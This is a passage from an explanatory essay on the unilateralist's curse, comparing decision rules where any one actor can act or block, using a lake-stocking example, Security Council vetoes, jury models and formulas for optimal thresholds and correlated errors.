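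Organisations can also mix the two rules. In the same shorter paper, Sah and Stiglitz consider several hierarchies, any one of which can accept a project. With m groups of n people, the chance of acceptance is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^m. If either of two pairs of towns can stock the lake when both its members agree, fish worth +1 would be accepted in 91% of cases and fish worth −1 in 5%. A single town would accept them in 84% and 16% of cases. Adding more layers brings the errors as close to zero as one likes, as long as each new judgment is independent of the others. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that only the cost of deciding prevents perfect screening.

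### Losses that leave no trace

When μ = 0, the two rules have the same expected loss, but the one-can-block rule looks far safer if they are judged only by the proposals that go ahead. With five actors and σ = τ, 40% of the proposals that go ahead under the one-can-act rule are harmful, compared with one in 64 under the one-can-block rule. The proof uses the same six draws from one bell curve as before. A proposal passes five vetoes only if −V is the smallest of the six. A proposal that passes is harmful only if −V is also above zero, which means all six draws are above zero, and the chance of that is one in 64.

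The loss comes from good proposals that never go ahead. The five vetoers reject 67% of the good proposals they consider, and none of these rejections produces an event that anyone could later point to. The damage from Austin's rabbits can be priced each year, but nobody can put a figure on a beneficial species that a cautious committee kept out, partly because nobody ever found out that it was beneficial. An overoptimistic actor sees what happens after it goes ahead, but an overpessimistic one gets no such feedback and can go on believing that each veto prevented a disaster.

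*EA and the current funding situation* similarly argues that, in charitable projects, failures by omission are less salient than failures by commission but no less real, and perhaps more likely. The essay also describes an informal veto: when someone asks for feedback on a plan and one person objects strongly, going ahead feels irresponsible, "even in cases where you should". This is one insider's impression, and the essay gives no count of abandoned projects, which would be hard to count because failures by omission are less salient.

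A group can usually reconsider a proposal it has blocked. If the five towns vote three times on fish worth +1, and their errors are new each time, the chance of at least one unanimous yes rises from 42% to 81%. For fish worth −1, the chance is still only about 0.03%. These figures come from Sah and Stiglitz's formula for mixed organisations, with n = 5 and m = 3. The gain disappears if the same town makes the same mistake at every meeting, as it probably would unless it had learned something in between. Repeating a vote is also easier than reversing a rabbit invasion, so the group has good reason to tolerate more wrongful vetoes than wrongful actions. How many more depends on how long the group has to wait and what it forgoes in the meantime.

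### Vetoes in practice

The United Nations Security Council comes closest to a standing rule that lets any one of several powerful actors block. Any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, though it also needs nine of the fifteen votes to pass. Besides the American vetoes on Israel, Bostrom and colleagues mention early Soviet vetoes of applications for UN membership, and Russian and Chinese vetoes on Syria.

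The pattern of vetoes can help distinguish national interest from honest disagreement. If vetoes came only from random errors by equally reliable members, each of the five would be the lone objector about equally often, and the objector would change from one resolution to the next. Repeated vetoes by one state on one subject suggest a lasting cause, most obviously an interest or an alliance. They don't prove this, since a state that misjudges a conflict may misjudge every resolution about it in the same way.

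A member's own stake in the outcome can do far more damage than noise in its judgment. Suppose one of the five members stands to lose from a proposal, and this lowers its estimate of the proposal's value by 2σ. If the proposal is worth +1σ to the world, the chance that all five approve falls from 42% to 8%. Even if better information led the other four to approve every time, the chance would only reach 16%, because the fifth would still refuse in most cases.

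Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, examine the political scientist Arild Underdal's claim that when states must all agree to a treaty, collective action goes no further than the least enthusiastic party will accept. That party differs from the most pessimistic judge because Underdal's states care only about their own payoffs and make no errors about the common good. The least enthusiastic party may understand the treaty perfectly well and gain less from it than the others.

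Money can persuade a state to drop its veto if it objects because the treaty is costly to it, but an honest pessimist needs evidence. In the 1980s the United Kingdom was the member most reluctant to accept a European directive on large power and industrial plants. Other members compensated the states that had sided with it, and the isolated British government eventually conceded, which looks like bargaining over costs. If the British had sincerely estimated that the directive would harm Europe, compensating their allies would have given them no reason to revise that estimate.

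Vetoes are also more common in practice than formal rules suggest. In figures that Hovi and Sprinz reproduce from a database of international environmental regimes, unanimity or consensus makes up 47% of the decision rules written into treaties, but 79% of the rules that members follow in practice. Evidently, many bodies choose not to outvote an objector even when their rules allow it.

A veto protects whatever is already in place, even when that is an action. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, any permanent member of the Security Council could have stopped the economic sanctions. Once the Council had imposed them, lifting them required a new resolution, so any permanent member could keep them in place. As Hovi and Sprinz put it, the final word passed from the sceptics to the proponents. In the model, the zero point moved, so V now measured the value of ending the sanctions compared with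 continuing them. The member with the lowest estimate of V was the one most in favour of sanctions. An expiry date would have moved the zero point back, since renewing the sanctions would then have needed everyone's consent.

From the mid-seventeenth century until the constitution of 1791 abolished the practice, the *liberum veto* let a single deputy end a session of the Polish–Lithuanian parliament, the Sejm, and void everything the session had passed. In a chamber of 150 honest but naive deputies who could each block a law, the law would need a true value of about 2.6σ to have an even chance of approval. The actual rule was harsher, because an objection to one law brought down all the others. Honest error is also a poor explanation of how deputies used the veto. Noble factions and foreign powers could stop the Sejm by winning over one deputy, whereas under majority rule they would have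 needed half the chamber, and a veto becomes easier for outsiders to acquire as more people hold one.

A veto has force only if the others can't go ahead without the objector. Underdal later limited his claim to "pivotal" parties, whose participation an agreement needs, and Hovi and Sprinz point out that even a superpower may not be pivotal. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change entered into force even though the United States repudiated it. The United States could withhold its own emission cuts, which made the treaty less effective, but it couldn't prevent other countries from making theirs. Each of the 44 states named in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can block its entry into force, but can't stop other states from choosing not to test.

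Sah and Stiglitz point out that vetoes are harder to maintain than permissions for a practical reason. A firm that can accept projects on its own need not tell anyone which ones it has rejected. Where any unit can veto, each unit has to tell the others what it has rejected, and they have to respect its decision. The five towns' agreement assumed that the towns would do both. If Town A could still secretly stock the lake, the other four would have no real veto, and the chance of stocking would depend on how many towns were willing to ignore the agreement and on the most optimistic estimate among them.

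## Estimating where the true values lie and how reliable the judgments are

The calculations so far took the prior mean μ, the spread τ and the noise σ as given. In practice the five towns would have to estimate them, mostly from past proposals and from how much the towns disagree about the present one. Either source can lead them to choose the wrong rule.

### Which proposals to count

The average outcome of all past proposals for the lake is a poor estimate of μ for the one the towns are arguing about now, because proposals still in dispute are an unusual sample. The towns will already have adopted the plainly good ideas and dropped the plainly bad ones.

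This problem also arises in court cases. Some disputes are more likely to settle than others, so the ones that reach trial are not a random sample. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, credit this insight to an article by Priest and Klein and find that it holds under nearly all models of litigation. The evidence does not support Priest and Klein's more famous prediction that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials. Proposals are probably similar, in that filtering removes the extremes but doesn't guarantee that the rest are half good and half bad.

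In the model with μ = 0 and τ = σ = 1, five naive actors disagree about two-thirds of proposals. The true values of these disputed proposals have a standard deviation of only 0.70, compared with 1 for all proposals, because the actors agree on most of the very good and very bad ones. A newcomer who judges the disputed proposals with the usual noise of 1 therefore has a noise-to-signal ratio of about 1.4. The newcomer would capture roughly 57% of the value attainable with perfect knowledge, compared with 71% when judging all proposals. With μ at +0.5, the disputed proposals averaged only +0.24, so someone optimistic about a whole field should be about half as optimistic about its disputed proposals.

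How bad a rejected proposal is likely to be also depends on the rule under which it was rejected. Suppose a sixth town joins the other five and finds a list of proposals that they considered but never carried out (again with μ = 0 and τ = σ = 1). If any one of the five could have acted alone, all five must have turned down everything on the list. The average true value is then −1.27, and only one proposal in 64 is good. If any one of them could have blocked, some of the rejected proposals had four supporters. The average is then −0.25, and 40% of the proposals are good. So an idea that anyone could have carried out but nobody did is much more suspect than one that somebody vetoed, provided the others really did consider it. Neither inference applies to a brand-new idea, because nobody has judged it yet.

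Medicine has good records on disputed proposals. According to *Evidence-based uncertainty*, a randomised trial is ethically hard to justify unless the expert community is rationally uncertain which treatment is better, a condition called "equipoise". *Treatment Success in Cancer* cites earlier research on trials that the US National Cancer Institute sponsored between 1955 and 2006, in which 25% to 50% of new treatments were superior to the standard ones, depending on the measure. *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials* describes a review of 743 of the institute's trials. The new treatment was better by a statistically significant margin in 24% of them, and the researchers favoured it in 41% of comparisons. The 24% figure probably understates the share of good treatments because small trials can miss real benefits, while the 41% figure may overstate it because researchers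 tend to like what they are testing.

With five actors and σ = τ, the one-can-act rule did net harm if fewer than about 36% of proposals were good. The range from the cancer trials extends both below and above 36%. So we could not determine from half a century of careful records in one field whether letting any one of five doctors impose a new treatment on everybody does net harm, even if we knew how noisy the doctors' judgments were.

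Online companies have more data because they constantly test product changes on their users. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) reports that the effects of such changes typically centre on zero but vary considerably, and shows this pattern for three programmes at Netflix. A firm with a large archive of comparable experiments can estimate μ and τ from it, but it has to correct τ for measurement error, which makes measured effects vary more than true effects. If the measured effects have a standard deviation of 1.25 and the typical error of an experiment is 0.75, the true effects have a standard deviation of √(1.25² − 0.75²) = 1. Without this correction, the firm would overestimate τ and underestimate the importance of noise. The archive also covers only a metric that the firm chose, which may not track the common good.

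Most decisions that worry people have no such archive, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison class. Austin could have pointed to seventy years of rabbit imports into Australia that had done little harm. That was the wrong class because the earlier rabbits were mostly domestic and his were partly wild, but he had little reason to think the difference mattered.

The rule can also change the class. Sah and Stiglitz note that the mix of projects an organisation sees depends on the incentives of the people who develop them, and so partly on which kinds of project it tends to accept. If any one of twenty funders can approve a proposal, people have reason to submit weak ones in the hope of finding an optimist, whereas if any one can block it, they may never write up a promising but odd idea. An average measured under one rule may therefore be wrong for the other.

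### Mostly good proposals with a few disasters

The earlier results on the sign of μ assumed that true values are symmetric around their average, but in many real pools they aren't. Suppose that 95% of proposals are worth +1 and 5% are worth −100, and that each of five independent actors approves 90% of the good proposals and 10% of the disasters. The first column shows the average value per proposal under each rule. The second shows the same average if the disasters are so obvious that nobody approves them. The third uses the original approval rates for good and bad proposals but reverses the values, so that 95% of proposals are worth −1 and 5% are worth +100.

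| Who decides | Rare disasters, sometimes missed | Rare disasters, always noticed | Rare triumphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows V | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.00 |
| One decider | 0.36 | 0.86 | 4.41 |
| Any one of five can act | −1.10 | 0.95 | 4.61 |
| Any one of five can block | 0.56 | 0.56 | 2.95 |
| Average proposal (μ) | −4.05 | −4.05 | +4.05 |

In the first column, nineteen proposals in twenty are good, so someone who judged by the typical proposal would choose the one-can-act rule and do net harm. The average value, μ, is −4.05, and its negative sign correctly favors the veto rule. The sign of μ gives the right answer here because the actors are exactly as likely to disagree about a disaster as about a good proposal.

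The second column has the same μ, but the one-can-act rule is the best of the fallible options and nearly matches perfect knowledge. The negative μ no longer favours vetoes because everyone rejects the disasters. Bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1 would have the same effect, since nobody would mistake a proposal worth −100 for a good one. So when the pool is lopsided, choosing a rule requires knowing both μ and how often a competent person would approve a disaster.

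Which rule is better depends heavily on the share of disasters each actor would approve. With five actors and the first pool, vetoes beat the one-can-act rule once that share exceeds about 1.6%, and the one-can-act rule does net harm above about 4.1%. Estimating the share to within a few percentage points seems very hard for a technology that has not yet gone badly wrong.

A group is slow to discover the mistake from experience. In the first pool, only about 2% of the proposals that go ahead under the one-can-act rule are disasters. There is a 65% chance that the first twenty all succeed, and a 12% chance that the first hundred do. During such a run, the group would see only good results from a rule that loses 1.10 per proposal on average.

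The third column favours the optimists, because missing a great success is a far larger loss than a failed attempt. Market economies may work a little like this. Armstrong observes that innovators pursue projects that most people think are worthless, and that most of these projects probably are. He thinks the curse is a fair warning to an individual entrepreneur, who is unlikely to succeed, but not an argument against entrepreneurship.

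According to *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026), Azevedo and colleagues showed in 2020 that a firm should run small tests on many product ideas, rather than large tests on a few, if the quality of ideas is fat-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. This advice assumes the firm can try an idea cheaply and then stop, so it doesn't apply to a proposal whose first trial is also its release into the lake.

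### Errors that everyone shares

The noise σ seems easier to estimate than μ because the actors' estimates can be compared, but the differences between them reflect only the part of the error that varies from actor to actor. If five towns' estimates differ by about $1 million, a typical error could be larger, because any error the towns share does not appear in those differences.

In the original example, the towns' errors ran from −1.4 to +1.4 and cancelled out. Suppose all five had also relied on the same fishery survey, which overstated the value of the fish by 1.2. With V = −1, the estimates would then be +1.6, +0.7, +0.2, −0.3 and −1.2. Three of the five towns now favour harmful fish, and the average estimate is positive. The estimates still differ from one another exactly as much as before, so nobody could detect the shared error from the five numbers alone.

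Shared errors also change the effect of each rule. The next table gives the chance that harmful fish (V = −1, σ = 1) go ahead when five naive towns decide.

| Correlation between the towns' errors | Any one can act | Any one can block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 58% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 1.5% |
| 1 (identical) | 16% | 16% |

At a correlation of 0.5, five towns that can each act alone do about as much damage as three independent ones. Correlation therefore reduces the curse, but it also greatly weakens the protection from vetoes. Five independent vetoes fail to stop the harmful fish in about 1 in 10,000 cases, and five vetoes with a correlation of 0.5 fail about 150 times as often.

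Estimating σ from the disagreement also overstates the benefit of pooling. Suppose the shared error and each town's separate error both have a standard deviation of 1, with μ = 0 and τ = 1. The disagreement suggests that σ is 1, but it is actually √2, or about 1.4. Under the false assumption that the errors are independent, averaging the five estimates would yield 0.364 per proposal and the one-can-act rule 0.211. With the shared error included, averaging yields 0.269 and the one-can-act rule 0.195. The gain from replacing the rule with averaging falls by about half, because averaging can't remove an error that all the towns share.

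The only direct way to measure the shared part of the error is to compare past estimates with what happened. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, could do this for language models because they used questions with known answers. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, such as judging whether a program was correct. Errors by open models from different families had a correlation of about 0.6. When they asked the same model again with some randomness in its answers, the median correlation was 1.00, so repeated polling of one model added almost no information.

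In the towns' case, a correlation of 0.6 would give a 38% chance of harmful action. Correlation also limits the accuracy of majority voting. By Li and Hai's formula, if each judge is right 80% of the time and errors have a correlation of 0.6, a majority vote would still be wrong about 14% of the time even with an unlimited number of judges, whereas independent judges would hardly ever be wrong. Predictions of committee losses fitted new questions less well when they assumed independence than when they allowed for correlation (R² of 0.84 against 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit). The tasks were benchmark questions, and the correlation among human experts or governments may be quite different.

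If there is no record of outcomes, one can at least count sources instead of heads. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from one guru. Acting on the guru's view looks multilateral, but it rests on a single judgment, and the 10% who disagree may have reached their conclusion from many directions. The same comment cites the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who treats agreement between forecasters who don't usually agree as especially strong evidence. (The commenter's advice is to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", since pressure to conform in opinion would make everybody's errors more alike.)

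Rare catastrophes are the hardest case. Armstrong points out that there is little data on them, so people have to rely on models, and different actors reach very different views. Their separate errors are therefore large. If the actors also borrow each other's models, their shared error may be large too, and there are no past outcomes to check it against.

### What the historical record can show

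If unilateral action has done good on the whole, μ may be higher than worriers assume. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Ellsberg when they concede that the record may count against them. The 2013 version also mentions Galileo, who on their principle should perhaps have heeded the Church, an implication they call "embarrassing". The published version keeps Ellsberg but leaves Galileo out.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* (Hornbein, 2020) adds the examples of Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. Few of these cases fit the model. Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and declined to pass it on as real, which is closer to a veto than to a unilateral act. Schindler saved people from the Nazis and Tubman saved people from slavery, but their opponents were not making honest mistakes about the common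 good. Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, did face opponents who were honestly mistaken, but other hospitals remained free to ignore him.

Ellsberg's case has a similar problem. Another commenter on the essay argues that most of the people who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had taken part in the conduct the papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence about the common good. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the relevant group might include outsiders, many of whom would have voted for the leak. This is reasonable but hard to apply in advance. As they say in the 2013 version about a dangerous scientific discovery, outsiders can't evaluate information they haven't seen, and showing it to them amounts to releasing it. An insider can at best imagine how informed outsiders would vote, so the decision again depends on one person's estimate.

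The reply that history is a biased sample has some force. Suppose 60% of unilateral acts did harm, and that people remember eight successes in ten but only two failures in ten. Then 73% of the remembered acts would be successes. But Bostrom and colleagues offer no count of forgotten failures, and their suggested explanation, that successes were "more extreme but less frequent", partly undercuts their point. If the successes were extreme enough, unilateral action did good on balance even though most of it failed, as in the pool of rare triumphs. The bias could also run the other way, since people are unlikely to forget conspicuous failures such as the introduction of rabbits to Australia.

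Hornbein's better argument is that forces still hold people back, including conformity, loyalty to friends, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things. Bostrom and colleagues think that such forces have weakened since the Enlightenment, at least in science, where people now win prizes for originality. In the model's terms, the two sides disagree about how far real actors are from naive ones, which neither side measures. If actors already hold back a good deal, asking them to hold back more could make matters worse.

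Hornbein also argues that where caution is warranted, as with weapons technology, people already understand the dangers and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. Two of Bostrom and colleagues' examples count against this. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which it had pieced together, because its staff thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and at first resolved to tell nobody. After war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Both acts were public-spirited and involved the most dangerous technology of the day. Bostrom and colleagues say it is perhaps too soon to judge whether either was a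 mistake, which makes it hard to tally good and bad decisions in the historical record.

One commenter grants that unilateral action has been good in the past but expects this to last only "until it suddenly isn't". Another objects that every age could have said the same. A record like the one in the pool of rare disasters would fit both views, since a long run of successes usually precedes the first disaster. Armstrong's point about safeguards gives a more specific reason to doubt that past results will continue, since a good record in fields with safeguards is weak evidence about fields without them. His example of a field without safeguards is leaded petrol in the 1920s, when governments had no effective way to catch and regulate pollution.

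A fair test would start from a list of proposals drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out, including those that nobody carried out. For each proposal, it would need the number of people who could have acted or blocked, what they believed at the time, and whether they were trying to serve the common good. It would then estimate V relative to what would otherwise have happened. A commenter on Hornbein's essay points out that if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, somebody else would have invented it slightly later, so the inventor's act mattered much less than the weapon did.

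Such a test would also have to compare unilateral action with a realistic alternative, such as a majority vote among the same people, and not only with nobody acting. Telling a pool with 50% good proposals from one with 36% would take about a hundred independent cases at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. A few dozen famous dissidents are too few, particularly if, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest, the outcomes of past innovations all depended on one large gamble and so aren't independent.

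Some fields come closer to meeting these conditions. Mutual funds record what they buy, and the market later prices the shares they passed over as well, so both kinds of mistake can be detected. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, a 2026 survey of how organisations combine their members' judgments, notes that Csaszar used mutual-fund data in 2012 to test the predictions of Sah and Stiglitz's model. But fund managers make the same sort of decision repeatedly, and no single purchase is a disaster for everyone, so even a clear result there would not establish μ for a new and dangerous technology.

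## Setting a stricter or looser threshold to correct for selection

An actor with rough figures for μ, τ, σ and N can work out how its position distorts the outcome and compensate by raising or lowering the estimate at which it acts, rather than using a cut-off of zero. It can do this even if it can't talk to the other actors. This involves two adjustments that are easy to confuse, one for noise and one for selection.

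The adjustment for noise draws the estimate towards the prior mean. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, an actor with estimate x should expect the true value to be

Best guess of V = (τ²x + σ²μ) / (τ² + σ²)

When σ = τ, the best guess is halfway between the estimate and μ. If μ = 0, the guess is half the estimate, so the adjustment changes no decision. If μ = −1, the estimate has to exceed +1 before the best guess is positive. In that case, a single decider who follows this rule earns 0.025 per proposal, whereas a naive one earned −0.020.

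To adjust for selection, an actor estimates V on the assumption that its own choice is decisive. In the lake example, Town A estimated that the harmful fish were worth +$0.4 million. With μ = 0 and τ = σ = 1, the adjustment for noise lowers this to +$0.2 million, and the town would still release them. But its choice matters only if the other four towns all decline, because otherwise the fish go into the lake anyway. If those four are naive, they all decline only when all their estimates are below zero. In that case Town A should expect the fish to be worth about −$0.7 million, so it should not release them. It can do this without hearing from the others, because it only has to consider the case in which its choice matters.

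Bostrom and colleagues point out that careful bidders at auctions do the same. They bid what they would expect the item to be worth if they learned they had won, a practice called bid shading.

### The best common threshold

Town A's calculation assumed that the other towns were naive. If all of them reason as Town A does, they will all be more reluctant to act, and their refusals will say less about the fish. The answer therefore has to be consistent for the whole group. Bostrom and colleagues suppose that every actor goes ahead only if its estimate exceeds a common threshold T, which is zero for naive actors. Everyone passes up a proposal worth V with probability Φ((T − V)/σ)^N, so the group's expected value is the average over the pool of

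V × (1 − Φ((T − V)/σ)^N)

The best T maximizes this average. Raising T slightly changes the outcome only when one actor's estimate is at T and all the others are below it. If such proposals were worth more than zero on average, the group would gain by lowering T, and if they were worth less, by raising it. So at the best T, a decisive actor whose estimate is exactly T expects the proposal to be worth zero.

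For two actors with μ = 0 and τ = σ = 1, the average simplifies to 0.564 × e^(−T²/4) × Φ(0.408 × T). It equals 0.282 at T = 0 and peaks at 0.308 when T = 0.54, the threshold that Bostrom and colleagues report. For larger groups, a spreadsheet can search for the peak.

| Number of actors | Best threshold | Expected value, naive actors | Expected value, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
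| 2 | 0.54 | 0.282 | 0.308 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.233 | 0.327 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 0.211 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 1.51 | 0.144 | 0.345 |
| 20 | 1.84 | 0.090 | 0.354 |

With five actors, a threshold of about 1.1 recovers nearly two-thirds of what naive actors lose compared with perfect knowledge. The towns release harmful fish (V = −1) in 8% of cases instead of 58%. However, they also fail to release fish worth +1 in 5% of cases, which naive towns almost never do. The five towns still carry out 51% of proposals, compared with 83% when they are naive.

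Extra actors make a naive group worse but improve a group that uses the best threshold. With more actors, the highest estimate is further above V, but its distance above V is more predictable. Its standard deviation falls from 0.67 with five actors to 0.53 with twenty, so a high threshold can cancel most of the overestimate. This benefit comes from the thin tails of the bell curve. With Laplace errors, the highest estimate does not become more predictable as the group grows.

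A group that uses the best threshold can't do net harm, because it could always choose one too high for anyone to reach, which gives the same result as nobody acting. At μ = −0.5, five naive actors average −0.065 per proposal. The group averages 0.055 if each actor adjusts only for noise, and 0.137 if they use the best threshold, about 1.35.

### Looser thresholds for vetoes

When any one actor can block, an actor's decision matters only if all the others approve, which is evidence that the proposal is good. It should therefore sign even if its own estimate is mildly bad. Because the two rules are mirror images, the best threshold at μ = 0 is the negative of the one for when any one actor can act. With five towns, each should sign unless its estimate is below −1.13, and with twenty, unless it is below −1.84. The expected value for five towns again rises from 0.211 to 0.332.

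Both corrections give the right result with the made-up errors from the lake example. If any one town can block and the threshold is −1.13, the fish worth +1 are released, because Town E, which blocked them before, has an estimate of −0.4 and now signs. The fish worth −1 are still blocked, because Towns D and E have estimates of −1.5 and −2.4. If any one town can act and the threshold is +1.13, two towns release the fish worth +1 and none releases the fish worth −1.

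Looser thresholds help most where good proposals are common. At μ = +0.5, five naive vetoers gain 0.435 per proposal. If each vetoes only when its estimate is below about −1.35, they gain 0.637, compared with 0.698 under perfect knowledge.

### Why no town gains by departing from the best strategy

If all five towns adopt the best threshold, none of them can do better by switching to a different one alone. This follows from a theorem that Armstrong proved in 2012 about identical actors who share the same goals and can't communicate. Each actor chooses a probability of acting for every observation it might make. If they all use the best shared strategy, no single actor can raise the expected result by changing its own. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*.

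The proof supposes that one actor could improve the result by changing its strategy. The expected result depends linearly on each actor's own probabilities, so making a small fraction of the change gives that fraction of the gain. Because the actors are identical, each of the n actors could make one nth of the change, and for small enough changes the gains would add up. The group would then have a better shared strategy, which contradicts the assumption that it was already using the best one.

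In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) extend the result to any game in which all players receive the same payoff. It also holds approximately if payoffs differ slightly.

The theorem covers only one actor changing at a time. Emmons and colleagues give the example of two identical self-driving taxis, with one group of passengers going home and another going to work. If the taxis have to use the same strategy, they do best by each tossing a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. Sending one taxi to each group earns 2. Neither taxi can improve the result alone, but together they can by taking different roles. Armstrong likewise thinks it plausible that assigning roles would beat the best shared strategy. He also shows that when that strategy is randomised, a single actor can change its probabilities without affecting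 the expected result, so it has no incentive to keep to them.

### Fifteen scientists and a unanimous jury

The same reasoning has a longer history in the study of juries. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) ask what happens when jurors consider the case in which their own vote decides the verdict. A unanimity requirement is a one-can-block rule in which conviction corresponds to going ahead. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that strategic voting undermines the protection this rule seems to give innocent defendants, and that the chance of convicting an innocent person may even rise with jury size.

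*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies their model to the one-can-act rule, using an example from Bostrom and colleagues. Several scientists have accidentally created a dangerous virus, and any one of them could publish the discovery. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad overall, with equal stakes either way. Each scientist has a favourable or unfavourable impression of publishing, which is right 75% of the time. The essay works out the case of fifteen scientists.

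Suppose that everyone with a favourable impression publishes. The choice of one such scientist matters only if the other fourteen all have unfavourable impressions. In that case, her impression cancels one of theirs, and the remaining thirteen make the odds 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, to one against publication. She should stay silent, so the naive strategy is not an equilibrium. But if all fifteen decide to stay silent whatever they think, she learns nothing from the others' silence. Her own impression is then the only evidence, and it favours publishing.

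The way out is for scientists with favourable impressions to publish only some of the time. Let g be the probability that they do so. A given scientist then stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75g if publication would be good and 1 − 0.25g if it would be bad. A favourable impression gives odds of three to one for publishing. To make its holder indifferent, the silence of fourteen others has to give odds of three to one against:

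((1 − 0.25g) / (1 − 0.75g))^14 = 3

This gives g = 0.145, so each scientist with a favourable impression publishes about 15% of the time. The table compares the result with other ways of deciding.

| Who decides (15 scientists, each right 75% of the time) | Publishes when it is bad | Fails to publish when it is good | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one, naive | 99% | about 1 in a billion | 49% |
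| Any one, strategic | 43% | 18% | 30% |
| One designated scientist | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Strategic scientists do much better than naive ones, but still worse than a single scientist chosen by lot. Even an unlimited number of them would be wrong about 42% of the time when publication is bad and 19% when it is good. In the towns example, by contrast, twenty actors using the best threshold easily beat a single decider, because their estimates can be mildly or strongly positive and a threshold can pick out the strong ones. A scientist in this model knows only "favourable" or "unfavourable", so she can only choose at random which favourable judgments to act on. Whether careful reasoning can overcome the curse therefore depends on how finely people can grade their own judgments.

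For a unanimous vote among fifteen people, the two error rates are reversed. Everyone with a favourable impression signs, and those with an unfavourable one refuse only about 15% of the time, because their refusal matters only if the other fourteen have signed. Bad proposals pass 18% of the time, compared with about once in a billion votes if everyone voted naively. Larger groups pass more bad proposals, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer say they may. Three strategic voters pass 11% of them, and the rate approaches 19% as the group grows.

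With equal stakes, the fifteen voters still block 43% of good proposals, so the veto leads to too little action. This can change if a good proposal gains twice what a bad one loses, so that a one-in-three chance of being good is enough to justify approval. In the corresponding equilibrium, voters with unfavourable impressions refuse only about 6% of the time. The group approves 81% of good proposals and 52% of bad ones, or two-thirds of all proposals when only half are good. A single decider with the same stakes would approve only 25% of the bad ones. So a group in which everyone has a veto may approve too much if its members rely on one another to object.

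There is some evidence that people do vote this way. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), a large fraction of the subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction under unanimity, against their own private information. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds mistrials and communication between jurors to the model, and both weaken the argument for voting strategically. If a split jury leads to a new trial, a lone holdout can't free the defendant. Jurors who have compared their impressions before voting learn nothing more from considering that their vote might be decisive.

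### Where the correction goes wrong

Choosing a threshold requires at least a rough idea of how many others could act. Suppose twenty towns could stock the lake, but each thinks there are only five and so uses a threshold of 1.13. They gain 0.289 per proposal, compared with 0.354 at the right threshold and 0.090 with no correction. If five towns each think there are twenty, they gain 0.280, compared with 0.332 at the right threshold and 0.211 with no correction. So a guess at N that is wrong by a factor of four is still much better than no correction.

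Wrong beliefs about how the others reason can do more damage. If four of the five towns are naive, the fifth should act only when its estimate exceeds about 3.3, which almost never happens. Its restraint raises the group's expected value only from 0.211 to 0.233, because the other four are still naive. But if all five use the 3.3 threshold because each believes the others are naive, almost nothing goes ahead, and the group's expected value is about 0.07, compared with 0.211 if nobody had corrected. In practice, a group may include some people who have read about the curse and others who haven't, with neither kind knowing how many there are of the other.

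Someone who expects others to go ahead regardless may instead hurry to act first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which each actor fears a disaster but trusts its own safety work more than its rivals'. The more harm an actor expects from a disaster, the lower its threshold for going first. The paper presents this as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism is different because each actor thinks it matters greatly who acts. Raising the common threshold would not reassure an actor that expects a less careful rival to go ahead.

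A group can also overcorrect by combining a majority vote with a stricter threshold. Five towns that decide by majority vote and vote naively earn 0.352 per proposal. If each town also requires an estimate above 1.13 before voting yes, to correct for the curse, they earn 0.214, almost exactly what they earned with neither correction. The majority vote already removes the selection of the most optimistic judge, so the threshold has nothing left to correct.

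This is the reasoning behind Armstrong's example of the chemist and the malaria molecule. He argues more generally that institutions adapt to past problems. Long international negotiations, for example, already make governments share their estimates before anyone acts. An actor who wants to correct for the curse should therefore first check whether the surrounding procedure has already done so. Armstrong similarly advises that a large technology firm that can reach a great many people at once should not rely on its naive first judgment, while a small firm whose product regulators could still withdraw has less need to worry.

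Shared errors make the threshold too strict for a similar reason. If all five towns rely on the same survey and make identical errors, the other towns' refusals add nothing to what Town A already knows. A threshold of 1.13 then yields 0.205 per proposal, compared with 0.282 for naive towns. *When Consensus Acquits*, a working paper on courts, notes that the standard treatment of collective verdicts assumes independent evidence. It considers judges who may have been captured, in which case unanimity is a reason for suspicion. Its example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if the judges were unanimous.

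### Simpler norms

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people can do the full calculation, because real values are rarely single numbers that can be added and compared, and people at best roughly approximate ideal reasoners. They therefore propose a broader *principle of conformity*, under which anyone acting for the common good in such a situation should become less likely to act or block alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias. Setting a threshold is one way to follow this principle.

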